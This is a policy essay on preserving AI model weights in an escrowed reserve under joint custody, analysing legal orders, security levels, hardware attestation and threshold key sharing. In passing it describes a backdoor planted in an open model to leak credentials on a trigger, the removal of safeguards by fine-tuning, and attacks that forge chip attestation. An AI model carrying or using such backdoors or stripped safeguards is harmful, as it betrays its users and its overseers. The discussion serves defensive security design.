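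A developer could reduce the uncertainty by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, or for a licence that names the holders, before distributing any shares. BIS might well grant a licence for a mediocre old model going to close allies. The developer could also distribute the shares while the weights don't need a licence, since section 734.19 requires one for the key only when the weights need one. But the regulations also require a licence for using a key to release controlled technology, so people who received their shares lawfully in 2026 could break American law by combining them in 2036 if the US government had restored the control in the meantime.

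The US government couldn't take back what foreign holders already had, but it could prosecute holders who travelled to the United States or cut their employers off from American technology. A retired Canadian judge with no American business is less exposed to these penalties than a Canadian university that relies on NVIDIA chips. Custodians should consider this exposure, along with nationality and place of residence, when choosing foreign holders.

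### Orders to hand over the weights

Under existing law, a US court can order an American developer to produce weights in its "possession, custody or control", subject to the ordinary legal tests. This can include files the developer keeps abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a similar question for cloud companies by requiring providers under US jurisdiction to produce customers' data that they control, wherever it is stored. Congress passed the act while the Supreme Court was considering a case in which Microsoft had refused to give investigators a customer's emails from a server in Dublin.

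The government still needs a warrant or other legal process under the act. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order on the grounds that it conflicts with foreign law. The act's own procedure for this applies only if the customer isn't American and doesn't live in the United States, and the foreign country has a suitable agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia do. A court can also forbid the provider from telling its customer about the order.

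For this reason, a data centre's location is a poor guide to which governments can give its operator orders. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal affairs director, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He said under oath that he couldn't, but added that it had never happened. If a depositor rented space from American cloud companies in Paris, Frankfurt and Tokyo, US courts would have jurisdiction over the operators of all three sites.

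The act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt what they hold, so an encrypted bundle on Amazon's servers in Frankfurt stays protected as long as Amazon can't access the key. Many customers let their cloud company manage their keys for convenience, but a provider that can decrypt data for a customer may also be able to decrypt it for a court.

The act gives the US government no power over a wholly foreign host that does no business in the United States. The host is still subject to its own government's orders unless an agreement like Estonia's protects the deposit.

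### Orders to change a model

A captured government might prefer to alter the model that everyone already uses. In late February 2026, according to press reports and Anthropic's account, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its limits on military uses of Claude. The disputed limits ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have used the act, so no court has decided whether it could have.

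The best-known power in the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. This power suits a factory that already makes the tyres the army wants, but it is less clear that it can force a company to retrain a model, or remove its safeguards, to make a product it has never sold. Under the Commerce Department's rules for these priority orders, a supplier can normally reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The government could reply that Anthropic already supplies Claude and that the safeguards are only terms of use. That argument would be stronger for contractual limits, which the company could waive, than for behaviour that engineers would have to train out of the model.

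Under the same rules, a supplier can normally refuse to provide something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. This exception might cover a model that a developer withdrew in 2023 and now keeps in an archive, but it wouldn't cover one that subscribers can still use, such as Claude Opus 3.

The act originally included a power to seize property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. President Truman did not rely on that power in April 1952, when he ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him just under eight weeks later and the owners got their mills back, but eight weeks would be ample time to copy a seized weight file.

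If a government ordered a developer to change its current model, a copy sealed earlier would stay unchanged, so investigators could still compare the two. The developer would have to deposit each model at launch for this to work, because a copy deposited at retirement might already include the changes.

### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have already made companies destroy models, though much smaller ones than Claude or GPT. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without properly telling them. It had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, delete any models or algorithms it had developed from users' biometric data, and confirm the deletions in a sworn statement.

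In 2022 the FTC used the same remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system, along with any models built on them. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received the material to delete it.

All three companies agreed to these terms to settle the FTC's claims, so the cases don't establish how a court would treat a developer that contested them. Losing an app's face recognition model is also a much smaller penalty than losing a language model that cost $100 million to train. But the Rite Aid settlement shows how a deletion order could reach a reserve without the regulator having to find the custodians, if it can make the developer identify them and send them the instruction.

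Copyright owners may be able to get models destroyed too, if the law treats the weights as containing copies of their works. American, British and German courts can order infringing copies destroyed in some circumstances. In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions within a week of each other about whether weights contain such copies.

| | Getty Images v Stability AI, High Court, London | GEMA v OpenAI, Regional Court, Munich |
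|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine German songs |
| Model | Stable Diffusion, which generates images | OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o language models |
| Evidence about the weights | Getty accepted that they didn't store its photographs | Simple prompts brought back recognisable lyrics |
| Ruling | The model is not an "infringing copy" | Lyrics memorised in the weights are copies |

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The judge in London decided that a model that had never contained an infringing copy could not be one itself. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The judges in Munich found that the parameters contained the lyrics in a form the model could turn back into text, and they didn't think it mattered that nobody could identify exactly which numbers held them. Both were first-instance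 rulings, so higher courts can still take a different view.

If the Munich reasoning stands, a German custodian that holds a readable copy of such a model may be infringing copyright just by storing it, whatever its reasons. Encryption wouldn't clearly help, because an encrypted copy of a song is arguably still a copy. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement and pay damages, but not to destroy GPT-4. German law also excludes destruction when it would be disproportionate, and nine songs are a tiny part of what a language model has learned. A library or court archive would have a better case for keeping a model than a commercial service, but an explicit legal exception for preserved models would be better still.

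Whether an order against the developer also covers the reserve depends largely on whether the developer still controls it. If the developer can demand its deposit back at any time, an American court can normally order it to do so. If it gave up this right years earlier, the court would have to pursue the custodians, and would need the help of foreign courts to reach those abroad. An irrevocable deposit therefore protects a model against orders to surrender or delete it, as well as against the developer changing its mind.

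Spreading custody across several countries also obstructs legitimate orders. An FTC order to destroy a model built on children's private data should be obeyed, and Anthropic's constitution allows for a legal duty to delete weights. A deposit agreement could require the custodians to follow a deletion order once independent courts in, say, two of their countries had recognised it. This would be slow, but delay matters less for a sealed copy that nobody is using.

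The developer should make the deposit before any dispute begins. American courts generally accept inability to comply as a defence against contempt, but not from someone who created the inability in order to escape the order. A developer that had sent every model to the same custodians on launch day for five years could cite that routine as evidence that it wasn't trying to escape an order. This would be much harder to argue if it had shipped its weights to Luxembourg the week after a regulator's first letter.

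## Hardware that decides where weights can be decrypted

Laws and deposit agreements can forbid copying weights, but anyone who holds a readable copy can still copy them. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. In January 2024 a strong model of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file carried a watermark, which may help a company identify who leaked a copy but can't undo the leak.

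As far as anyone knows, nobody broke into either company. Both had given copies to outside researchers or customers, and a single careless or dishonest recipient was enough to leak the weights. Custodians with readable copies could leak them in the same way.

Whoever gets the weights can also change them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that relatively few training examples can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its abilities intact. Other changes are hard to spot. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public data set and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in an open Alibaba model, which then gave away a project's access credentials whenever its input contained a trigger. In a separate experiment, two other companies planted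 a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A leaked copy is therefore a poor substitute for a reserve, because investigators couldn't rely on it unless its fingerprint matched one that the developer had registered earlier.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted the defences for model weights into five levels, based on which attackers each level should usually stop.

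| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central control of storage, approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their routine operations | Protection of the weights while in use, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
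| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage with no network connection, no backup route to the keys |

Each RAND security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, because one badly protected copy makes the defences around the others pointless. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable.

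OpenAI said in June 2024 that several people had to approve any grant of access to the storage holding its research models' weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, but didn't claim that these would stop states that specifically targeted it. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither company appears to have claimed SL5.

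Even SL3 takes a lot of work. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) breaks it down into 262 controls, which an organisation should be able to introduce within six to 12 months.

Two-person approval protects much less when many people can give it. Suppose 5% of staff are dishonest, the invented rate used earlier, and any two authorised people can approve access. With five authorised people, the chance that at least two are dishonest is 2.3%. With 20 it is 26%, and with 100 it is 96%. The dishonest ones would still have to find each other, but this risk helps explain why some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Even with fewer authorised people, one boss could order two employees of the same company to approve access.

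### Scattered copies and the moment of decryption

RAND's advice deals only with theft and copying, not loss, so its recommendation to keep few copies in few places doesn't necessarily rule out a reserve with copies in several countries. Its SL5 policy of having no backup route to the keys makes sense for a company worried about spies, but a reserve that followed it could lose a model by losing the key. When RAND considers attacks by states, it mostly means foreign states. It warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

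For the most part, an encrypted copy on a disconnected disk carries a different risk from weights held ready to run. At SL5, RAND recommends storage with no network connection for everything except production use, and a retired model in a reserve isn't in production. As long as the key is stored elsewhere, custodians can distribute encrypted copies widely and still tightly control the readable ones.

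But this protection ends when somebody decrypts the model. The weights and the data key are then on the same machine, perhaps during an emergency that has already drawn attackers' attention, and perhaps with operators who have never decrypted a model before. Test restores create the same exposure. Suppose custodians run a three-day test every year for 30 years. If a readable copy leaks at a hypothetical rate of 1% a year, and the risk depends only on how long it is exposed, those 90 days carry a total risk of about 0.25%. But an attacker who knows the date needs only a few hours to copy the file. If each test carries a 1% risk however short it is, the total rises to 26%, the same as for a copy that was readable for all 30 years.

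A slow connection makes the weights harder to steal. A link limited to 10 kilobytes a second can carry roughly 2,500 tokens a second, enough for many users at once, but copying 2.1 TB over it would take more than six years, or almost two if a thief first compressed the file to 4 bits per weight. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how useful such limits are. In a reserve, they would not protect the 32-byte data key, which could be sent in about three thousandths of a second. A thief who already had one of the scattered encrypted copies would need nothing else. The machine therefore has to protect the key as well as the weights, even from the people who run it.

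### A key for one approved machine

Confidential computing uses the processor itself to control where weights can be decrypted. The chip encrypts the memory a program is using, so the computer's administrator can't simply read it. It also produces an attestation, signed evidence of what hardware and software is running. In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step in protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production. Gekker and colleagues report that developers and cloud companies are now working on it together, but that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and production systems.

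OPAQUE, an American company that specialises in confidential computing, released an open standard in September 2026 for connecting attestation to the release of a key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how this standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, works. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet to receive the key. A program called a key broker then enforces them:

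1. The program that will run the model (the workload) asks the broker for a challenge, a value that is valid only once. This prevents a machine from presenting evidence left over from an earlier, legitimate launch.
2. The workload has a transport key for receiving the secret. The private half should stay inside protected memory.
3. The processor signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the transport key and a measurement of the workload. The measurement is essentially a fingerprint of the software, so altered software gives a different result. If the conditions require it, the graphics processor supplies evidence too.
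4. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to a chip maker it trusts, that nobody has revoked the certificates and that the evidence is fresh. It also compares the measurement with the developer's conditions.
5. If everything matches, the broker seals the decryption key so that only that workload can open it. If anything doesn't match, it sends no key.

Suppose a custodian in Luxembourg rents a server to restore a model, and the server's owner has secretly added code that copies the weights to another disk. If that code is in the software that the chip measures, the measurement changes and the broker withholds the decryption key. But the broker still sends the key if the approved software has a flaw that lets someone read the weights, because the measurement matches the expected value.

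The developer can also withdraw permission later. Presumably this prevents only future launches, since nobody can take back a key that a machine has already saved.

### What the 91 tests establish

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. But the public demonstration runs the broker and the workload as one ordinary Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key.

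The public test suite has 91 cases, and all of them pass. They check the protocol's logic, such as whether the code responds correctly to the evidence it receives. But they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. A custodian who ran them would have good reason to think that the reference code follows the protocol, but would learn nothing about their own server, which has to be tested separately.

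The tests also can't protect against a stolen chip key. An attacker who has extracted the key that a chip uses to sign its evidence can put a valid signature on a false description of a machine. OPAQUE acknowledges this and cites published research on such attacks.

OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the idea. In February it announced that it had raised $24 million at a valuation of about $300 million, with Intel's investment arm among the backers (OPAQUE, 2026). The platform it launched in June runs on confidential-computing hardware from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA (OPAQUE, 2026). An open specification is more useful than a sales claim because outsiders can check it for mistakes, but the manifest is still a developer preview.

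The bigger problem for a reserve is that the developer decides where the weights can be decrypted and can change those conditions later. OPAQUE designed the standard this way to protect developers from customers who run models on their own premises. A captured developer could shut down the reserve by changing the conditions. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the custodians both the right to sign conditions and control of the broker when it deposits the weights.

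### Requiring several custodians to approve

A designer could extend this exchange to require the consent of several custodians, though OPAQUE's standard does not include this feature. In the simplest version, the broker would wait for signed approvals from three of five custodians before releasing the key. But the broker would still hold the whole key, so whoever controlled its machine might be able to skip the approvals.

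It would be safer to do without a central broker and have each custodian hold a share of the data key:

1. The recipient starts the approved workload on a protected machine and asks the five custodians for access.
2. Each custodian sends its own random challenge.
3. The machine returns signed evidence covering the challenges, the measurement and the transport key.
4. Each custodian checks the evidence with its own software and decides separately whether the release condition has been met.
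5. Custodians who approve seal their shares to the transport key. When three have arrived, the workload rebuilds the data key in protected memory and decrypts the weights there.

With threshold decryption, the custodians could send partial results instead of shares. Either way, they gain a say in what the recipient does with the model, which splitting the key alone can't give them. They can approve a workload that answers questions but never exports the weights. If the workload also never saves the data key, it needs their shares again after every restart, so they can end access by refusing.

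A measurement is just a number, so to know what they were approving, the custodians would need people they trust to read the source code, build the program independently and confirm that they get the same number. This is feasible for at least some software. OPAQUE says two independent builds of its development kit matched in all 5,948 files.

Gekker and colleagues warn that approval by several AI agents is weaker than approval by several people, because agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes and fall for the same tricks. If five custodians all consulted the same AI assistant to check the evidence or judge whether the emergency is real, their five approvals could amount to one. That assistant might also be the captured model in the emergency that the reserve is meant for.

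### A sealed module for the whole model

Confidential computing on ordinary servers involves dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", a purpose-built device that would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. Users could send a question and get an answer, but the device would have no command for reading out the weights. The design resembles the hardware security modules that protect the internet's root key, except that it has to hold and run a whole model. RAND had called for something similar in 2024.

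Engineers would keep the weights in write-once memory inside the module, separate from the area for questions and answers. A second circuit would monitor the module for operations that shouldn't happen. Write-once memory would be particularly useful in a reserve, because nobody could quietly retrain the model in place. A host in another country could then run the model for a court without being able to copy or change it. The custodians would still need some control over who could switch the module on, since a government that seized a working one could otherwise use the model without extracting the weights.

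No such device exists yet. Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years from production. They cite leading firms' estimates that just developing a case that can resist attacks by states would take 18 months to four years. Partly on the basis of a workshop with 14 experts, they rank the idea eighth in importance among their priorities, but not among the ten most cost-effective. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that several of the paper's recommendations could bring it more business, though building these modules isn't one of the examples they give.

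Several technical problems remain. The case has to enclose what is effectively a complete graphics processor, which is much harder to protect than the simple chips in existing security modules. A large model wouldn't fit on one processor. The 2.1 TB file needs at least 12 NVIDIA B200s, which have 180 GB of memory each, so one module would have to hold them all or several modules would need protected connections between them. The makers also need a way to fix faults in the module's internal software without giving attackers access or invalidating the module's attestation.

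A user could also train an imitation of the model on its answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving less detailed output, adding noise to it and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they consider the problem unsolved. It should be less serious for a reserve with a few vetted users than for a public service with millions.

Gekker and colleagues want the device to erase its secrets when it detects tampering, as the root key's modules can. But a government that only wanted to destroy the model could drill into the case to trigger the erasure, so encrypted copies elsewhere would still be necessary.

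### The chip maker's signature

Attestation replaces trust in the machine's operator with trust in the company that made its chip. The chip signs the evidence with its key, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms that this key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who controlled the manufacturer's signing key could certify an ordinary computer as a protected one, and custodians would send it their key shares.

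Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a captured American government could try to order one of them to issue a false certificate. No such case is publicly known, and the company might well resist in court, but custodians in five countries who all relied on the same manufacturer would share a single point of failure.

An attacker may not need the manufacturer's help. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted signing keys from Intel machines by attaching less than $1,000 worth of equipment to a server's memory, and could then pass off unprotected software as protected. The attack requires physical access and control of the server's operating system, so it is hard for a distant hacker but quite easy for a dishonest data centre operator or for police who raid the building. People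 running a reserve have more reason than most to worry about both.

Custodians can choose particular machines in advance, inspect them, record the public key of each machine's chip, lock the machines up and release key shares only to them. An attacker then couldn't obtain the shares with a false certificate for a different computer or a key extracted from another chip. This still depends on guards, and on the manufacturer not having kept copies of the chosen chips' private keys. The hardware check is best treated as an extra barrier to an attacker who has already got past some of the people protecting the weights.

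### Whether the lock would still open in 2056

A decryption condition that only a 2026 chip can satisfy becomes a problem once those chips are gone. Processors fail, and manufacturers eventually stop fixing flaws and stop publishing the lists of revoked certificates that a broker checks. Running an old model decades later may well require software that imitates its original hardware. If the conditions require genuine original chips, the broker will correctly reject the imitation, and nobody will be able to open the model. Today's attestation systems also rely largely on signature methods that a quantum computer could break, which would let an attacker forge the evidence.

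The custodians need a way to replace the approved chips and software every few years. But anyone who can change the conditions for decryption can also weaken them, for example by approving software that exports the weights. Changing the conditions should require approval from at least as many custodians as releasing the weights, and independent experts should examine new software before the custodians approve it.

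Whoever sets up the escrow has to decide whether the key shares can exist outside the hardware. If each share is locked in a device that releases it only to an approved machine, three dishonest custodians can't decrypt the model just by pooling their shares, but the key could be lost if the devices fail. Shares on paper can outlast any manufacturer, but three custodians could then agree to ignore the rule that the model be decrypted only on approved machines.

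One compromise is to lock a 3-of-5 set of shares in hardware for normal use and keep a separate 4-of-5 set on paper. At the invented rates used earlier, the paper set would have a 0.003% chance of leaking the key. It would have an 8.1% chance of being unusable, but that would matter only if the hardware had also failed.

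## What the cases share, and a design tested against them

In every case so far, at least one person, company or government could have leaked, surrendered, destroyed or misused the asset without anyone else's consent. The table covers what each party was able to do, including actions that would have broken its own rules.

| Case | Who alone could leak or surrender it | Who alone could destroy it | Who decides on release or use | Has anyone tested recovery? |
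|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's retired models | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Only for models it still serves, such as Claude Opus 3 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | The US government, while its order lasted | Access returned when the order ended |
| Commercial software escrow | The agent or the supplier | Nobody, while both have copies | The contract, or a court if the supplier objects | If the customer pays for it |
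| Domain registry escrow | The agent or the registry | Nobody, while both have copies | ICANN | Yes, in rehearsals and real takeovers |
| Internet root key | ICANN could use it by forcing the card boxes | ICANN | ICANN's staff and the volunteer officers | Signing, about four times a year |
| IACR election key | Nobody | Any of the three trustees | All three trustees | It failed when needed |
| Multichain | Apparently whoever controlled the chief executive's cloud account | The same person | A group of servers, supposedly | Apparently not without him |
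| Clipper chip | The US executive branch | The US executive branch | The US executive branch | Hardly anyone used it |
| eMudhra's weak keys | Anyone who tried small numbers | eMudhra | eMudhra | Yes, but the practice run produced the weak keys |
| Estonia's data embassy | Estonia's government, or Luxembourg if the data are readable | Estonia's government | Estonia's government | The agreement doesn't require it |
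| CLOCKSS | Any host | Nobody | 18 of 24 board members, with at most two against | Yes, dozens of times |
| Venezuela's gold | The Bank of England | Nobody | British courts | Still blocked after seven years |
| Weight Custody Manifest | The developer | The developer | The developer | Company trials, and public tests with artificial evidence |

Several of these organisations divided control formally but not in practice. Clipper's two agencies answered to one president, Multichain's servers apparently ran under one man's account, and ICANN keeps its volunteers' cards in its own building.

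Any CLOCKSS host could leak articles, which would do little harm, but no host could destroy the archive. In the IACR election, no trustee could leak the result alone, but any of them could destroy it, and one did so by accident. A reserve of closed weights must guard against both leaks and loss, so it needs many copies of the encrypted file and a key that can be recovered without all of its holders.

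Deciding whether to release something was easiest where outsiders could check the facts, as with the articles CLOCKSS releases. If weights were held in reserve in case their developer was captured, the custodians would have to settle a question more like the dispute over who controlled Venezuela's gold, and in far less time.

### How many shares one country may hold

A government can put pressure on every holder within its reach, so it is safest to assume that all the shares in one country will act together. In a t-of-n scheme, t shares open the deposit and n − t + 1 shares are enough to block it. To stop any single government from doing either, no country may hold more than

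min(t, n − t + 1) − 1

shares. Dividing n by this limit and rounding up gives the smallest number of countries that will do.

| Scheme | Shares needed to open | Shares needed to block | Most one country may hold | Fewest countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7 makes it harder to force a release but easier to block one, so the shares have to be spread over an extra country.

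The rule protects only against governments acting separately. If a 3-of-5 key is spread 2-2-1 over three countries, any two of the governments together hold three or four shares, which is enough to open the deposit or block it. Putting each share in a different country prevents this, because two governments then hold only two shares.

In general, resisting any k governments acting together takes at least 2k + 1 countries. The k countries with the most shares must hold fewer than half of them, or they could open the deposit or block its opening. The next k countries hold no more than that, so the 2k countries together hold less than the total, and at least one more country must hold the rest.

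A share counts against every country whose government can reach the holder, the holder's employer or the place where the share is stored. If a Japanese custodian works for an American company, her share counts against both Japan and the United States.

### Published proposals for joint custody

The published proposals mostly concern new models that several countries would develop together, and many give little detail about who would hold the weights. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single, highly secure international institution as the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. If that institution also kept all the weights, anyone who captured it would get them.

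*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for countries such as France, Canada and South Korea, which have AI talent and computers but can't individually keep up with the United States and China. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, publish them or combine these options. Uppsala University (2026) similarly argues for a partnership that guarantees its members access to its models and a say in how they are trained and controlled. A guarantee of access is weaker if one member hosts the only copy of a model and can deny it to the others.

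Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note its author calls work in progress, proposes the closest thing to a split key for weights. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If technically feasible, it would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to all nine, and two-thirds would have to agree to decrypt them. This is meant to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it seized the project's data centres once AGI existed.

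If each founding member held one share of the key, this would be a 6-of-9 scheme. The United States couldn't open the deposit alone, and it would need three allies to block a release. The five English-speaking members, which already share intelligence, could together block a release but would need one more share to force one.

The proposed voting rules give the United States more power than the key would. Releasing weights is a "major decision" that needs two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could veto any release, but six of the other eight founding members could still combine their shares and decrypt the weights. The treaty would have to specify whether and when they were allowed to do this despite an American veto.

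A split key also protects only the copies that nobody is running. Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States, where the data centres would have readable weights whenever they ran the model. The note proposes giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches. These might stop a seized data centre from running, but if one leader could use them alone, any of the nine governments could shut down the project.

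Other proposals would build the lock into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and nobody can use them outside approved settings until an oversight body grants a key. This would restrain the developer, but the oversight body would become a new single point of failure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that chips accept new rules only with signatures from several parties. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might take fewer signatures. A reserve could use a similar scheme, in which approving new decryption software should take more signatures than correcting a host's address. But an update can also change how the chips accept later updates, so the signatories could approve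 one apparently minor change and lose their say over all later ones.

Reuel and colleagues define shared governance of a model as an arrangement in which all parties must agree to its training or use. That suits partners who each want a veto over a joint product. But in a reserve, it would let any one custodian, or a government pressing that custodian, permanently block access to the model.

### A worked design

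This illustrative design is for an American developer depositing a 2.1 TB model. Five custodians each hold one share of a 3-of-5 key: a university library in the United States, a foundation run by retired judges in Canada, an academy of sciences in Japan, an escrow company in Switzerland and a press freedom organisation in Uruguay. Five other organisations in at least three countries each store an encrypted copy, at a total cost of about $2,900 a year.

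1. **Deposit.** The developer deposits the model on the day it launches and gives up any right to withdraw it. Before distributing the shares, it gets an American export licence that names the foreign holders and covers their later use of the key.
2. **Audit.** An independent auditor runs the model, compares it with the one in public use and registers its fingerprint. Two teams with separately written software check that the data key has its full 32 bytes and opens the bundle.
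3. **Yearly checks.** The hosts answer random challenges about their copies. The custodians show that they still have their shares, then renew the shares and erase the old ones. They also practise a full recovery with a small dummy file, with two custodians absent.
4. **Test restores.** Every five years, the custodians recover and run the real model on a machine with no network connection, without the developer's help.
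5. **Replacement.** At the start, each custodian names two successors who meet the same conditions. Three custodians are enough to give a successor a new share.
6. **Release condition.** A court, parliament, election authority or listed news organisation can apply. Three custodians must each find, with published reasons, that the developer or a government with power over it has secretly altered the model in use, withheld it, or stopped independent experts from examining it.
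7. **Delay.** The custodians publish the application, and the hosts wait 14 days before sending the encrypted file to a recovery site. The custodians run the model there and answer the applicant's questions, but don't give anyone the weights.

The auditor has to record exactly which version the developer deposits. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that the United States may start letting different countries use versions of the same AI system that differ in ability. If the Canadian and American versions differed, an investigator in Ottawa could mistake an official restriction for tampering.

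In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss the similar problem of how a country testing another's model can be sure it is the right one. Protected hardware could show that the tested weights match those in public use, but they warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against the best-equipped states. They add that physical inspection can often substitute for better technology. For the deposit, inspectors could watch the developer's staff take the weights from a server that was answering customers and calculate the fingerprint on the spot.

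The five-year interval for real test restores is a compromise. If each test carries a 1% risk of a leak, the invented figure used earlier, six tests over 30 years carry a total risk of about 6%, compared with 26% for yearly tests. But with the longer interval, a change in software could make the instructions useless for almost five years before anyone noticed. The yearly dummy run should catch some of these problems, but not a failure that only appears with a file of several terabytes.

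If the custodians had both the encrypted file and the key, only their promise would enforce the 14-day delay. Separate hosts keep the file, so three impatient custodians would still have to persuade a host to break its agreement. This barrier is fairly weak, because one host out of five is enough, and it disappears if somebody has already stolen an encrypted copy.

Storage is a small part of the cost. Two recovery sites in different countries, each with the two eight-processor servers the full model needs, would cost between $1.3 million and $3.2 million at the prices quoted earlier, plus staff and replacement machines.

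### The design under pressure

Suppose first that somebody bribes the Uruguayan custodian. The briber learns nothing about the key from one share, but needs only two more to rebuild it. If each of the other four custodians has a 5% chance of giving the briber a share, the risk of a leak rises from 0.12% to 1.4%. If the dishonest custodian instead withholds the share, and each of the others has a 10% chance of losing theirs, the risk of being unable to open the deposit rises from 0.86% to 5.2%.

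The yearly renewal doesn't help while the bribed custodian remains in place, because the briber gets the new share as well. It helps once the others find out and appoint a successor. Detection would depend on signs such as unusual payments and on tips from staff. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI, and a reserve could pay for both.

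An order from the developer's home government is a harder test. In June, Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the United States had effectively used what some people in Europe had called a "kill switch". Suppose a similar order now requires the developer to recover every copy and forbids the custodians to help anyone abroad. The developer can't recover the deposit, because it gave up that right. The American library has to withhold its share, but the other four custodians can still open the deposit because only three shares are needed.

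This result depends on the four custodians outside the United States being beyond its reach. If the Swiss escrow company has an American owner and the Japanese academy gets most of its research money from American companies, the United States may influence three of the five shares. It could then block a release or, with enough pressure, force one, so the design would fail even though it passes a simple count of countries. The custodians also have to be willing to risk prosecution in the United States, because the government could revoke the licence.

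A legitimate order to delete a dangerous or unlawful model could still take effect once courts in two of the custodians' countries had recognised it.

If two custodians disappear, all three that remain must take part to open the deposit. Leaving the two places empty for 30 years would give a 27% chance of losing the key, assuming each remaining custodian has a 10% chance of losing its share over that period. If the yearly check reveals the absences and successors take over within a year, the chance of losing the key during the gap is about 1%.

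The other custodians should treat the two missing shares as stolen, since the people who held them may be in prison. They should renew the shares at once and erase their own old ones. The police may already have two of the old shares, so finding one more would let them open the deposit.

Finally, suppose two bodies each claim to be the lawful government after the American election, and both apply to the custodians. The release condition doesn't require the custodians to decide who won. They can answer both sides' questions without giving either the weights.

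The custodians' own governments may not let them stay neutral. Canada and Japan might recognise one side, Switzerland and Uruguay the other, and each might forbid its citizens to help the side it doesn't recognise. If the American library can't act either, no three custodians are free to cooperate. A rule that custodians must serve both claimants or neither would stop either side from getting the model alone, but there still wouldn't be three custodians able to work together. The weights would then survive but nobody could use them, much like the gold in London.

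The design therefore copes fairly well with bribery and disappearances if the custodians carry out their checks. It copes with an order from the home government if they are as independent as they look on paper. A disputed government could still paralyse it.

### Objections to a reserve under joint control

The reserve could help someone seize power. A group planning a coup could claim that the lawful government had captured the developer, convince or frighten three custodians, and get a capable assistant that its opponents couldn't monitor. Forethought's note lists concentration of power among the risks of a joint AI project compared with well-regulated private development. It also argues that a coalition of democracies would be less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear the others and insist on safeguards.

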